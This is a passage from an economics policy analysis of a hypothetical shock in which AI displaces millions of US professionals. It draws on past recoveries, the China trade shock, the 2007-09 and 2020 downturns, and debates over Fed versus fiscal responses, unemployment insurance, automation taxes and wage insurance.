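Output started growing again in the spring of 1991, but employment didn't. A year later, payrolls were only 0.2% higher, compared with 3.1% in a typical recovery, according to Cullison's *The Case of the Reluctant Recovery*, from the Richmond Fed. A typical recovery would have left the country with 2.9 million more jobs. Cullison checked whether companies had been eliminating managers. Supervisory jobs fell by 1% that year, when they would usually have grown by 2.2%, a shortfall of 3.2 points. The shortfall for production jobs was 3 points, so he concluded that the recession had not hit supervisors any harder than production workers.

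The first half of 1992 is the closest the Fed has come to the choice it would face after the illustrative shock. GDP was growing at an annual rate of more than 4%, according to the figures in the Kansas City Fed's history, while unemployment rose from 7.3% to 7.8%. Consumer prices were up about 3% on a year earlier. The Fed could have held rates because growth was strong, but it cut them by a full point between April and September, and inflation stayed at around 3% in 1993. The decision was easier than it looks now, because officials did not yet know that growth was so strong. The economists who date US recessions did not announce until December 1992 that the latest one had ended in March 1991.

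### Factory towns and Chinese imports

The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Imports of furniture, clothing and other Chinese goods soared. As a result, the United States had lost 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs in all by 2011, according to MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor. That is 200,000 jobs a year over about twelve years, and the illustrative shock would be 25 times as fast.

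Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the damage by comparing local labour markets. Each area had its own mix of industries before the imports arrived, so a town that made chairs was much more exposed than one that made aircraft parts. Some imports might have grown because Americans wanted more of a product, which would not harm local factories. The economists therefore used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's own expansion.

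In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) examined whether the affected areas recovered after Chinese imports stopped growing as a share of the market around 2010. Manufacturing employment, total employment and income per person were still lower in exposed areas in 2019. The shock accounted for 55% of the fall in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing between 2000 and 2019. Few people had moved away or been hired by other industries, and low-paid workers had lost the most earnings. Consumers everywhere gained from cheaper goods, but even with generous estimates of that gain, a substantial share of local areas seemed to have become poorer in absolute terms.

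In 2025 the same three economists, with two others, published *Places versus People*, which followed individual workers. After 2010 the exposed areas regained as many jobs as they had lost, mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants. But most of these jobs went to young people and immigrants who had not been working there when the factories closed. Few of the former factory workers changed industry, and on average they did not recover their earnings. These losses would not be visible in local job counts alone.

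The loss of factory jobs to Chinese imports barely showed in national unemployment, which was 4.4% in late 2006 and 3.5% in late 2019. The Fed was responding to the whole economy when it cut its rate to 1% by 2003 and kept it there until mid-2004. Household debt was rising quickly, from about 70% of GDP in 2000 towards 100% in 2007, and the low rates supported a housing boom that gave work to some of the men who had lost factory jobs. That work disappeared when the boom ended. Government transfers replaced little of the lost income. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2013 that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced wage income per adult by about $549 and raised government transfers per person by about $58.

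Fed officials saw the pattern but were unsure of its cause. In *The Jobless Recovery*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Bernanke (2003) noted that manufacturing accounted for 2.4 million of the 2.8 million jobs lost since March 2001. He cited private estimates that trade might explain a third of the manufacturing losses, but put more weight on productivity. Factories were producing 50% more than in 1990 with fewer workers. Delli Gatti and colleagues cite a similar split for the decline in manufacturing jobs between 1991 and 2007, a third from imports and two-thirds from productivity.

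Other economists suspected that the labour market had become worse at moving people between industries. Erica Groshen and Simon Potter calculated the share of employment in industries that either shrank or grew throughout both a recession and the year after it. The Atlanta Fed (2010) reported that this share was about 50% after the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, 57% after 1990–91 and 79% after 2001. Bernanke called such evidence "suggestive but not conclusive", because a slow recovery for any other reason would look the same. Economists would have the same argument about the displaced professionals in the illustrative shock.

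Of the five episodes, the factory layoffs are most like the AI shock in their effect on careers, since people lost jobs that didn't come back while the country as a whole got richer. But unlike the professionals in an AI shock, most of the laid-off factory workers earned less than the national average. Their lost spending was too small to cause a recession and they owed too little to threaten the banks, so the Fed never had to choose between helping them and meeting its inflation target. Professionals would also have an advantage over factory workers in finding new work. *Job Loss in the United States, 1981-2001* finds that more educated people who lost their jobs were more likely to be working again afterwards and to have full-time jobs.

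### Household debt and the slump of 2007–09

Before the 2007–09 recession, households owed nearly 100% of GDP, and many had borrowed against houses whose prices were about to fall. In *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?* (2014), Atif Mian and Amir Sufi tested whether the resulting cut in spending caused the job losses. They compared US counties by how much of their net worth households lost when house prices fell between 2006 and 2009.

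The test compares businesses that sell to people nearby, such as restaurants and shops, with factories, which sell all over the country. If households that had lost wealth cut their spending, restaurants should lay people off mainly in the counties with the largest losses, and factories should lay people off everywhere. Layoffs followed this pattern. An explanation based on employers' own problems, such as uncertainty about regulation or a lack of bank credit, would have to account for why job losses followed local house prices only at businesses with local customers. Mian and Sufi checked several of these explanations and found that they did not account for the result.

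An earlier version of the paper used the pattern across counties to estimate the national effect, and attributed about 4 million of the 6.2 million lost jobs to the fall in household demand. This estimate is less certain than the county comparison because it assumes that the spending cuts hurt factories as much as they hurt restaurants. Factories' losses were spread too evenly across counties to measure this directly.

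With Kamalesh Rao, they also estimated in 2013 that people cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, and by more in poorer and more indebted neighbourhoods. American homes are now worth almost $60 trillion, so a 10% fall in house prices would reduce spending by $300–420 billion a year, more than the $288 billion that the displaced professionals would cut directly. Homeowners have more equity today than in 2007, so the true figure would probably be smaller. The total fall in spending would still depend heavily on whether the professionals' lost salaries brought down house prices.

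Mian and Sufi found little sign that the affected counties adjusted. Wages there hardly fell relative to other places, factories didn't expand to use the available workers, and few people left. Delli Gatti and colleagues instead see the slow recovery as a repeat of the 1930s, with manufacturing in place of farming. They argue that a lack of credit can't have been the main problem, because large companies had plenty of cash and inflation-adjusted Treasury bill rates were negative. Their evidence counts against a simple shortage of bank loans, but it is consistent with households repaying debt and not wanting new loans, and the county pattern fits that explanation better.

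On top of the Fed's rate cuts and bond purchases, Congress passed a stimulus of about $800 billion in 2009 and extended unemployment benefits to as many as 99 weeks in some states. Even so, payrolls took more than six years to return to their previous peak. In a typical recession since the Second World War they took 21 months, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Are Jobless Recoveries the New Norm?* (2010).

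The 2007–09 recession hurt office workers less than blue-collar workers. Bobkoff (2010), in *Downturn hits blue collar workers hard*, quotes the labour economist Andrew Sum as saying he had never seen a postwar recession with such lopsided effects. The layoffs of 2007–09 therefore provide little evidence of how professionals' spending would change if they lost their jobs in large numbers.

*Employment, hours, and earnings consequences of job loss* uses the same surveys as Farber's paper, extended to 2015. It shows that the rate of job loss in the Great Recession was the highest on record and that re-employment was very low. But people who moved from one full-time job to another lost fairly little pay on average, and a substantial minority earned more than before. Most of the cost of job loss came from not finding full-time work. This is the best evidence from the five cases that stronger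 total spending could help displaced people directly. It applies to professionals only if other employers still want their skills, and the fall from $150,000 to $75,000 in the earlier example assumes that they mostly don't.

### Replacing lost pay in 2020–21

Between February and April 2020, US employers cut about 22 million jobs. Most professionals worked from home and kept their salaries, while many restaurant, hotel and shop workers lost theirs. Using payroll records, Tomaz Cajner, Leland Crane and colleagues found that employment in the lowest-paid fifth of jobs was still 20% below its February level at the end of June.

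The Fed could cut its rate by only 1.5 points, and it bought trillions of dollars of bonds. Congress did far more, approving about $5 trillion of support over a year, including payments of up to $3,200 per person and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed until July 2020. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of the people who qualified for regular unemployment benefits could receive more than they had earned at work. Household income after tax rose in the second quarter of 2020, during the deepest fall in output since the 1930s.

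Bank-account data show that in ordinary times, people who lose their jobs cut their spending by about 6%, even with benefits. But in the spring of 2020, people receiving the larger benefits spent around 10% more than before the pandemic. When the $600 supplement ended, their spending fell by about 14% in a month, close to the 12% drop that Ganong and Noel had measured when ordinary benefits ran out. Delinquencies on most kinds of debt fell, partly because lenders had paused many payments.

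The labour market recovered from the 2020 shock in less than a third of the time it took after 2007. One reason, unrelated to policy, is that nearly four in five of the people unemployed in April 2020 said they were on temporary layoff, and most of them went back to the same employer. By 2022, restaurants and warehouses were so short of staff that the lowest-paid tenth of workers had the fastest pay growth. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that this reversed about a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low pay.

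Consumer prices also rose, by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, and the Fed raised its rate from near zero to more than 5%. Economists still dispute how much of the inflation came from the transfers. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries, which had given less support, and estimated that US support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found in 2023 that higher energy and food prices and shortages of goods such as cars explained most of the early rise, while the tight labour market became more important later.

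In 2020 the government replaced people's incomes while factories, ports and restaurants couldn't supply everything they wanted to buy. If AI did the displaced professionals' work, the economy would still produce as much as before, so the same transfer would cause less inflation. It would cause some, because the data-centre boom is already straining supplies of chips, power and electricians, and inflation is higher now than when the pandemic began, when it was below 2%. Congress also replaced incomes for only a little over a year, expecting most of the jobs to come back, whereas the displaced professionals' jobs might not.

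### What came back after the rate cuts

In the three cases from 1990 to 2009 where people lost their jobs for good, total spending recovered after the Fed cut rates, although it took years when the rate was stuck at zero. Those workers' earnings recovered less reliably. The clearest example is former factory workers in towns exposed to Chinese imports, whose pay had still not caught up even when national unemployment fell to its lowest in half a century.

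Rate cuts may not fully explain the recoveries. Hall and Kudlyak (2020) found that once unemployment had peaked in a US recession, it fell by about 0.55 percentage points a year, whatever the Fed and Congress did. At that speed, unemployment of 7% would take about five years to return to 4.2%. The Fed could still have limited how high unemployment rose before the peak, which their finding doesn't cover. They were writing in May 2020, and unemployment then fell much faster, by almost 11 points in 20 months.

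The spring of 1933 was an exception to the general pattern, because a monetary change restored the farmers' incomes first and total spending followed. The recovery of low-paid workers after 2020 is a weaker exception, since transfers and returning jobs accounted for much of it.

None of the five past shocks combined rising output with a sharp fall in professional pay. The nearest was 1992, when output grew quickly. *White-Collar Wages Decline, Study Reports*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a report that found office workers' pay had been falling after the boom in finance and property ended. But only 2.4% of managers and professionals were unemployed in February 1991, during the recession of the early 1990s. If 5 million of the 30 million people in the exposed occupations lost their jobs and none found another, about 17% would be unemployed.

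## Dividing the work between the central bank and the government

In 1990 the Fed began cutting interest rates and Congress agreed to raise taxes. Economists disagree about how much damage such a conflict does because they disagree about whether the Fed can control total spending on its own. If it can, then after mass layoffs of professionals Congress would only have to support the people who had lost their careers, but if it can't, Congress would also have to help end the slump.

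### The case for leaving total spending to the Fed

Scott Sumner, an economist who wants the Fed to target total spending, thinks it can hit that target without help from Congress. He argues that the Fed moves last, so it can cancel the effect of fiscal policy on total spending, which economists call monetary offset. If Congress sends out $100 billion and the Fed expects this to push spending above its target, the Fed raises rates until the extra spending disappears. If Congress cuts $100 billion, the Fed lowers rates. In his view, Congress can change who gets the money but not how much is spent in total.

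Sumner points to 2013 as evidence that the Fed can offset a large budget change even when its policy rate is at zero. Payroll taxes went up in January, automatic spending cuts began in March, and the federal deficit fell from about $1.1 trillion to $680 billion in a year. Growth picked up anyway, while the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month. Growth might have been faster without the cuts, so one year can't settle the question, but it is some evidence for this view.

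The Fed can also decide faster than Congress. The FOMC meets eight times a year and held two emergency meetings in March 2020, whereas Congress took 16 months to extend unemployment benefits in the recession of 1990–91. But a rate cut usually takes a year or more to have most of its effect, while a household can spend a government payment the day it arrives. Congress passed its first large pandemic package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, and payments began in April. It moved that fast because the emergency was obvious. An AI shock with rising output and record profits would be less obvious, so Congress would probably act slowly, as it did in 1990–91.

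Inflation is currently the main weakness of this position. Rugaber reported in November that accelerating prices had led many Fed officials to signal support for further rate increases. Even under Sumner's preferred target, the Fed would not cut its rate after the illustrative shock if inflation were 3.5%. Supporters of spending targets generally accept this and think other policies should address job losses that occur while total spending stays on track.

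### The case for leaving it to budgets

Some central bankers look first to those other policies. Cook thinks education and workforce programmes may suit AI unemployment better than rate cuts do, but still sees "a role for monetary policy". Her colleague Michael Barr went further in February, saying that if AI raises the natural unemployment rate, the country would "certainly" need policies that the central bank doesn't control. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), he listed education, job training, competition and tax policy, and said all of them are outside the Fed's remit.

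At Yale University in November, Barr returned to the question of who gets the income. Workers' share of national income fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If the salaries in the illustrative shock became profits and payments to AI suppliers, the share would fall by roughly another two percentage points. Barr thought much would depend on competition between AI companies. If competition makes AI cheap, small businesses could use it to expand and hire, but if a few companies dominate, their owners would keep most of the gains. Interest rates have very little influence on which of these happens.

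Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, made a similar point in February about AI, trade barriers and slower population growth. "Monetary policy will not be at the centre of the action," he said. Carmichael (2026), in *Tiff Macklem can’t save you*, explains the reasoning using the example of coders, saying that a firm that has decided to automate their work won't rehire them because of a rate cut. But Carmichael adds that ordinary business cycles continue during a structural change, and lower rates might still help with those.

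Cook and Barr don't deny that the Fed can raise total spending, and Sumner's supporters don't claim that it can give an analyst a new career. They disagree over whether the Fed would need the government's help to raise total spending. It probably wouldn't if it faced a 1.4% shortfall with a policy rate of nearly 4%, but it might if share prices and AI investment also collapsed and the rate reached zero.

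### Paying for transfers with new money

In 2016, former Fed chair Ben Bernanke proposed a way to combine monetary and fiscal policy. Congress would create a special Treasury account at the Fed in advance. In a deep slump, the FOMC would decide how much new money to put into the account, and Congress and the president would decide how to spend it. After the illustrative shock, $480 billion would replace all the income the displaced households had lost in a year.

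When a government borrows to pay for a tax cut, people who expect higher taxes later may save some of it. If the tax cut is paid for with new money that the central bank never withdraws, there is no debt to repay, so people should spend more of it. Jordi Galí compared the two methods in *The Effects of a Money-Financed Fiscal Stimulus* (2020), using a standard central-bank model. Money-financed stimulus raised output much more than debt-financed stimulus, but the advantage was much smaller when the policy rate was stuck at zero, because much of the effect came from the new money pushing interest rates down.

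Claudio Borio of the BIS and two co-authors argued in 2016 that financing government spending with new money saves little compared with borrowing. The new money would end up as banks' reserves, and the Fed pays interest on those. At today's rates, $480 billion of reserves would cost the Fed about $19 billion a year, roughly what the Treasury would pay on short-term debt. The Fed could stop paying interest, but banks would then lend to each other at rates near zero, and the Fed would lose control of the policy rate. It would have to either pay the interest or accept more inflation.

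The Fed could also lose its independence under the scheme. Congress would have a reason to press for a larger deposit each time it wanted to spend, and the FOMC would have to refuse in public. To guard against this, Bernanke's design lets the FOMC choose the amount, but Congress could change the law. With inflation at 3.5%, the FOMC would also have little reason to use the account unless spending fell much further than in the illustrative shock.

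### What unemployment insurance would pay

The government would support incomes to some extent without any new decision, because people who earn less owe less tax and people who lose their jobs can claim benefits. These automatic stabilizers work in every downturn, but state caps keep unemployment benefits small relative to high earners' lost pay.

The professional in the earlier mortgage example earned $150,000 a year, or $2,885 a week. California capped weekly unemployment benefits at $450 in 2005 and kept that cap for the next twenty years. The table uses three states' rules as of late 2025.

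| State | Weekly cap | Share of weekly pay | Usual limit | Most the household can receive | Share of a year's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 10% | 12 weeks | $3,300 | 2% |
| California | $450 | 16% | 26 weeks | $11,700 | 8% |
| New York | $869 | 30% | 26 weeks | $22,600 | 15% |

California's unemployment benefit would cover about half of this household's mortgage payment, leaving nothing for other expenses. A federal–state programme can add 13 weeks of benefits when unemployment is high and rising. In states that use the programme's broader test, an unemployment rate of 7% would be enough. Even with the extra weeks, the Californian benefit would total only $17,550.

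Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill in October 2026 to change this, and presented it as preparation for AI layoffs. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set national minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The illustrative shock raises unemployment to only 7%, so 5 million professionals could lose their jobs without the country reaching that threshold, though some states might.

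For high earners, the cap on weekly benefits matters more than the time limit. At $450 a week, 52 weeks of benefits come to $23,400, while half of the professional's old pay for 26 weeks would be $37,500. Raising the cap would cost much more after this kind of shock than after an ordinary recession, because the claimants would have been well paid.

If benefits replaced half the pay of all displaced professionals for a full year, instead of the tenth assumed so far, their net income loss would fall from 80% of pay to 40%. The shortfall in spending would halve to 0.7% of GDP. The extra benefits would cost $240 billion a year.

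The Fed would respond to higher benefits by raising interest rates. With inflation at 3.5%, halving the output gap would raise the balanced-approach rule's policy rate from 3.85% to 4.55%. Total spending might end up about the same, as Sumner's argument implies, but more of it would come from displaced households paying for food and housing, and less from people with secure jobs buying homes and cars on credit. Anyone particularly concerned about displaced households therefore has a reason to prefer the benefits, even if they don't raise total spending.

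### What happens to tax receipts when pay becomes profit

Automation would reduce the tax revenue that pays for benefits. A single person earning $120,000 in 2026 owes about $17,600 in federal income tax. The worker and employer together pay another $18,400 in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health insurance for older people. The total is $36,000, or 30% of the salary. For 5 million such workers, it comes to $180 billion a year.

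Federal corporate tax at 21% would recover $63 billion from the employers' $300 billion of extra profit. AI suppliers, which receive the other half of the saved payroll, pay tax only on what remains after their costs. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it, so a supplier that keeps buying chips for its data centres may owe very little for years. Unemployment benefits add about $60 billion to federal and state spending. If taxes on dividends and suppliers' profits brought back $25 billion, government finances would be about $150 billion a year worse off, the figure used earlier.

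State governments would make this worse. Almost all have to balance their operating budgets, so they would raise taxes or cut spending during the slump as their income tax receipts fell.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (November 2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues modelled how automation affects public finances in the longer run in countries that tax labour more than capital. Their model of the European Union has a private sector and tax-funded public services such as health care and education. Labour income is taxed at 37% and capital income at 19.6%. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less.

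The change in the deficit, as a share of the economy, is

$$\Delta d = (1+\tau_c)\,\Delta s_E - (\tau_L - \tau_K)\,\Delta s_L$$

Here $s_E$ is the share of the economy that goes to public services, $s_L$ is workers' share of income, and $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_c$ are the tax rates on labour, capital and consumption. Workers' share falls by about 4.5 points, and labour is taxed 17.4 points more than capital, so the government loses revenue worth 0.79% of the economy. Public services add 0.09% to the deficit because wages, which make up most of their costs, rise. After rounding, the deficit grows by 0.87% of the economy, even though output is 12% higher.

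Tax receipts rise in this scenario, but by less than the economy grows. Whether that is enough depends on how much voters want public services to grow. If services grew by 7.3%, the deficit wouldn't change, but Bastani and colleagues calculate that people would want them to grow by 11.3%. If governments kept services exactly as they were, the deficit would fall by 1.54% of GDP. Governments could also ease the pressure on their budgets by tying pensions and other cash benefits to prices or wages, both of which grow more slowly than output.

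Foreign ownership makes the deficit much larger. If foreign investors paid for all the new machines and took the income home untaxed, the deficit would grow by 2.9% of the economy, whether or not public services expanded. Taxing the income where the machines operate would cut the increase to 0.8% or less. Foreign ownership matters more for Europe than for the United States, where many of the largest AI suppliers are based.

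In the model, wages rise by 2.8% and everyone who loses a task finds other work, so it leaves out the cost of mass unemployment. It describes a country some years after the shock. In the United States, the deficit would first jump because of lost jobs, and might then stay higher because income had shifted from heavily taxed salaries to more lightly taxed profits. Social Security is especially vulnerable, since payroll taxes pay for most of it and its reserves are already due to run out in the early 2030s.

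### Why competing firms might automate too much

Benefits and taxes deal with the results of automation, while *The AI Layoff Trap* deals with the cause, attributing excessive automation to competition between firms. In its basic model, $N$ identical firms in one industry can each replace some of their workers, starting with the tasks that are easiest to automate. Replacing a worker saves the firm $s$ but reduces the industry's sales by $\ell$, of which the firm itself loses only $\ell/N$.

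The fraction of jobs each firm automates when it acts alone, and the fraction that would give all the firms the highest profit, are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

The larger $k$ is, the faster the remaining tasks get harder to automate. Suppose there are seven firms, a worker costs 100 and AI costs 30, so $s$ is 70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay elsewhere and used to spend half their income on this industry's products, so $\ell$ is 35. With $k$ at 100, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. Automation raises their profits by less than 2% of the original payroll at the 65% level, compared with about 6% at the 35% level.

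A firm can't escape this by holding back on layoffs, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. A monopolist doesn't have this problem because it bears all the lost sales that its layoffs cause. Better AI makes the problem worse because each firm expects to win customers from the others by producing more, but none does when they all produce more.

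Falk and Tsoukalas then test six remedies in the model.

| Remedy | Effect on excessive automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (equal payments to everyone) | None | Sales rise by the same amount whether or not a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it |
| Retraining | Reduces it | Displaced workers recover more income, so each layoff costs the industry fewer sales |
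| Giving workers a share of profits | Reduces it | Workers spend some of the profits, but a firm gains nothing by sharing voluntarily |
| Agreement between firms | Doesn't last | Each firm earns more by breaking it |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales that its rivals lose |

In the example, the best tax is 30% of the wage. For a $120,000 job that is $36,000 a year, about as much as the federal taxes lost with the salary. Wage insurance or severance pay would work like retraining. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their income instead of 30%, the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17, mainly because each layoff would do less damage.

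Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no central bank, which weakens its case for a tax. If the Fed lowered rates enough to replace the spending that displaced workers cut, firms as a group wouldn't lose sales, although some industries would lose customers to others. The trap therefore matters most when the policy rate is near zero or when inflation prevents the Fed from cutting. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry, and Falk and Tsoukalas show that the trap shrinks when owners spend part of their profits. As evidence of the trap, they suggest looking for profits that fall while layoffs spread, but they say too few workers have been displaced so far for this pattern to be visible.

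In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give a different reason to slow automation, one that doesn't depend on lost sales. In their model, displaced workers need time to move to new occupations and can't borrow much in the meantime. Automation takes their income now in return for higher output later. A firm weighs the two at the interest rate investors use, but a worker running out of money values income today much more. So firms automate too quickly, even if each is a monopolist. The government would do best to slow automation, unless it could get enough money to the workers directly.

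This argument is stronger for professionals with a large mortgage and little cash than for those with savings. It still holds after the Fed restores total spending, because the workers still can't borrow. So while the Fed has room to cut rates, it is a better argument for a tax than the layoff trap is.

### Objections to taxing automation

To tax automated tasks, the government has to define what counts as one. If a law firm replaces ten associates with software, officials can count the lost jobs, but they can't count the associates a new firm never hired because it used AI from the beginning. The new firm would pay no tax and could undercut the old one. Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could make a reasonable estimate from payroll and purchasing records, and that even an imprecise tax would help.

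Companies could also move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and suggest agreements between countries or a charge at the border, like those some governments use for carbon emissions. Both would take years to negotiate.

Even a large tax might not save many jobs. The company that replaced $1 billion of analysts with $300 million of AI services would pay another $300 million under a tax of 30% of the wages it replaced, and would still save $400 million. The tax wouldn't change its decision, and the main benefit might be the money raised. The tax would be more likely to change the decision for tasks where AI and people cost nearly the same, but those are also the tasks where the country gains least from automation.

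Taxing automation can also slow growth, and growth helps pay for benefits. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that the best tax on robots falls to zero over time. The tax protects people who chose their occupations before the robots arrived. It is no longer needed once they retire, because younger workers chose their occupations with the robots in mind.

Governments could reduce the incentive to automate more simply by taxing labour less, because they would not have to define an automated task. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. But cutting payroll taxes would reduce revenue when the government needed it most, so Congress would have to raise taxes on capital at the same time.

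### Debt, delay and the law

BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) warns that near-record public debt and higher interest rates leave many governments less room to respond to a recession. Government bond prices could also fall more often and more sharply, partly because hedge funds now hold many of these bonds with borrowed money. US federal debt held by investors is about as large as GDP, and the interest costs around $1 trillion a year.

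For the illustrative shock, the cost of borrowing looks manageable. Borrowing another $240 billion a year for five years would add nearly 4% of GDP to the debt. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that each extra 1% of GDP in debt raises interest rates by about 0.02 percentage points, so rates would rise by less than 0.1 points. Replacing the whole $480 billion a year for ten years would add 15% of GDP to the debt and about 0.3 points to rates. These are average effects, though, and the sudden jumps in rates that the BIS fears would hit mortgage borrowers just when the Fed was trying to help them.

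The Constitution lets only Congress authorise federal spending, and the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed buy Treasury bonds from investors but not directly from the Treasury. Under these rules, a money-financed transfer would need Congress to approve the payments, the Treasury to sell bonds to pay for them, and the Fed to buy bonds from investors, as it did in 2020–21. The Treasury account at the Fed that Bernanke proposed would need a new law.

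Congress has several bills to consider, but none is close to becoming law. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) pairs the unemployment bill with proposals for "fair contributions" from data centres. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would create a federal trust fund for workers and require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay for it, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Supporters quoted in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the money would go to job training and a stronger safety net. Wyden and Kelly are both Democrats, whose party was in the minority when they introduced the bills. If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to be reintroduced.

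Congress could avoid most of the delay by writing the conditions for help into law before a shock. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that payments start automatically when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a point above its low of the previous year. In the illustrative shock, unemployment rises by a quarter of a point a month from January. The average would reach Sahm's threshold in March, and the official figures would show it in early April, after only a quarter of the layoffs. But her indicator also reached the threshold in the summer of 2024 without a recession, partly because more people were looking for work. Payments triggered by a false alarm would be expensive with inflation above 3%.

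### Wage insurance, payments and public ownership

The table compares four kinds of support, with rough costs for the illustrative shock.

| Support | When the money could arrive | Cost per year | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits at half of old pay | Weeks after a layoff, if the law is already in place | $240 billion more than now | People still looking for work |
| Wage insurance for half of the lost pay | Once someone starts a new job | $90 billion | People who take worse-paid jobs |
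| Equal payments to all adults | Weeks after Congress approves them | $720 billion | A general fall in spending |
| Public fund that owns shares | Years, unless the fund already exists | Depends on how many shares it buys | A lasting shift of income to owners |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between someone's old salary and a lower new one, usually for a couple of years. If it covered half of the fall from $150,000 to $75,000, the household would have $112,500 a year, and its mortgage payments would take 40% of its income instead of 61%. The $90 billion figure is based on 3 million of the 5 million finding jobs at half their old pay of $120,000. The other 2 million would get nothing from wage insurance, so it can't replace unemployment benefits.

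The United States has tried this on a small scale for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the programme's minimum age of 50. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the next few years, and the programme probably paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. But it paid at most $10,000 over two years and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, which would rule out the professional in the example. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. More recently, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a scheme for workers displaced by AI and estimates its cost.

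A programme limited to people who lose their jobs to AI would need a way to identify them, but employers often don't know or won't admit that AI was the reason for a layoff. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by recommending better support for people who lose a job for any reason.

Equal payments need no such test, but very little of the money goes to people who lost their income. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber found that Americans spent about 40% of their stimulus payments in 2020. At that rate, offsetting the $288 billion that displaced households stopped spending would take $720 billion, or about $2,700 for each adult. A displaced professional with a net loss of $96,000 would get the same $2,700 as everyone else. The payments could end a recession and still leave professionals with almost all of their losses.

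Public ownership would give everyone a share of the profits that replaced the salaries. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund, funded by oil revenue. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, which a national fund would distribute to all adults. Such a fund would rise in value when AI made companies more profitable, which is when many workers would need it.

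The payouts would be small unless the fund were very large. Suppose it had owned a tenth of American shares before the illustrative shock, a stake worth about $6 trillion. If the total value of American shares rose by $4.7 trillion, the fund would gain $470 billion. Paying out 4% of that gain each year would provide $19 billion, or $3,800 for each displaced professional if nobody else received anything. The federal government now puts $1,000 into a share fund for each child born between 2025 and 2028, but the children can't withdraw the money until they turn 18.
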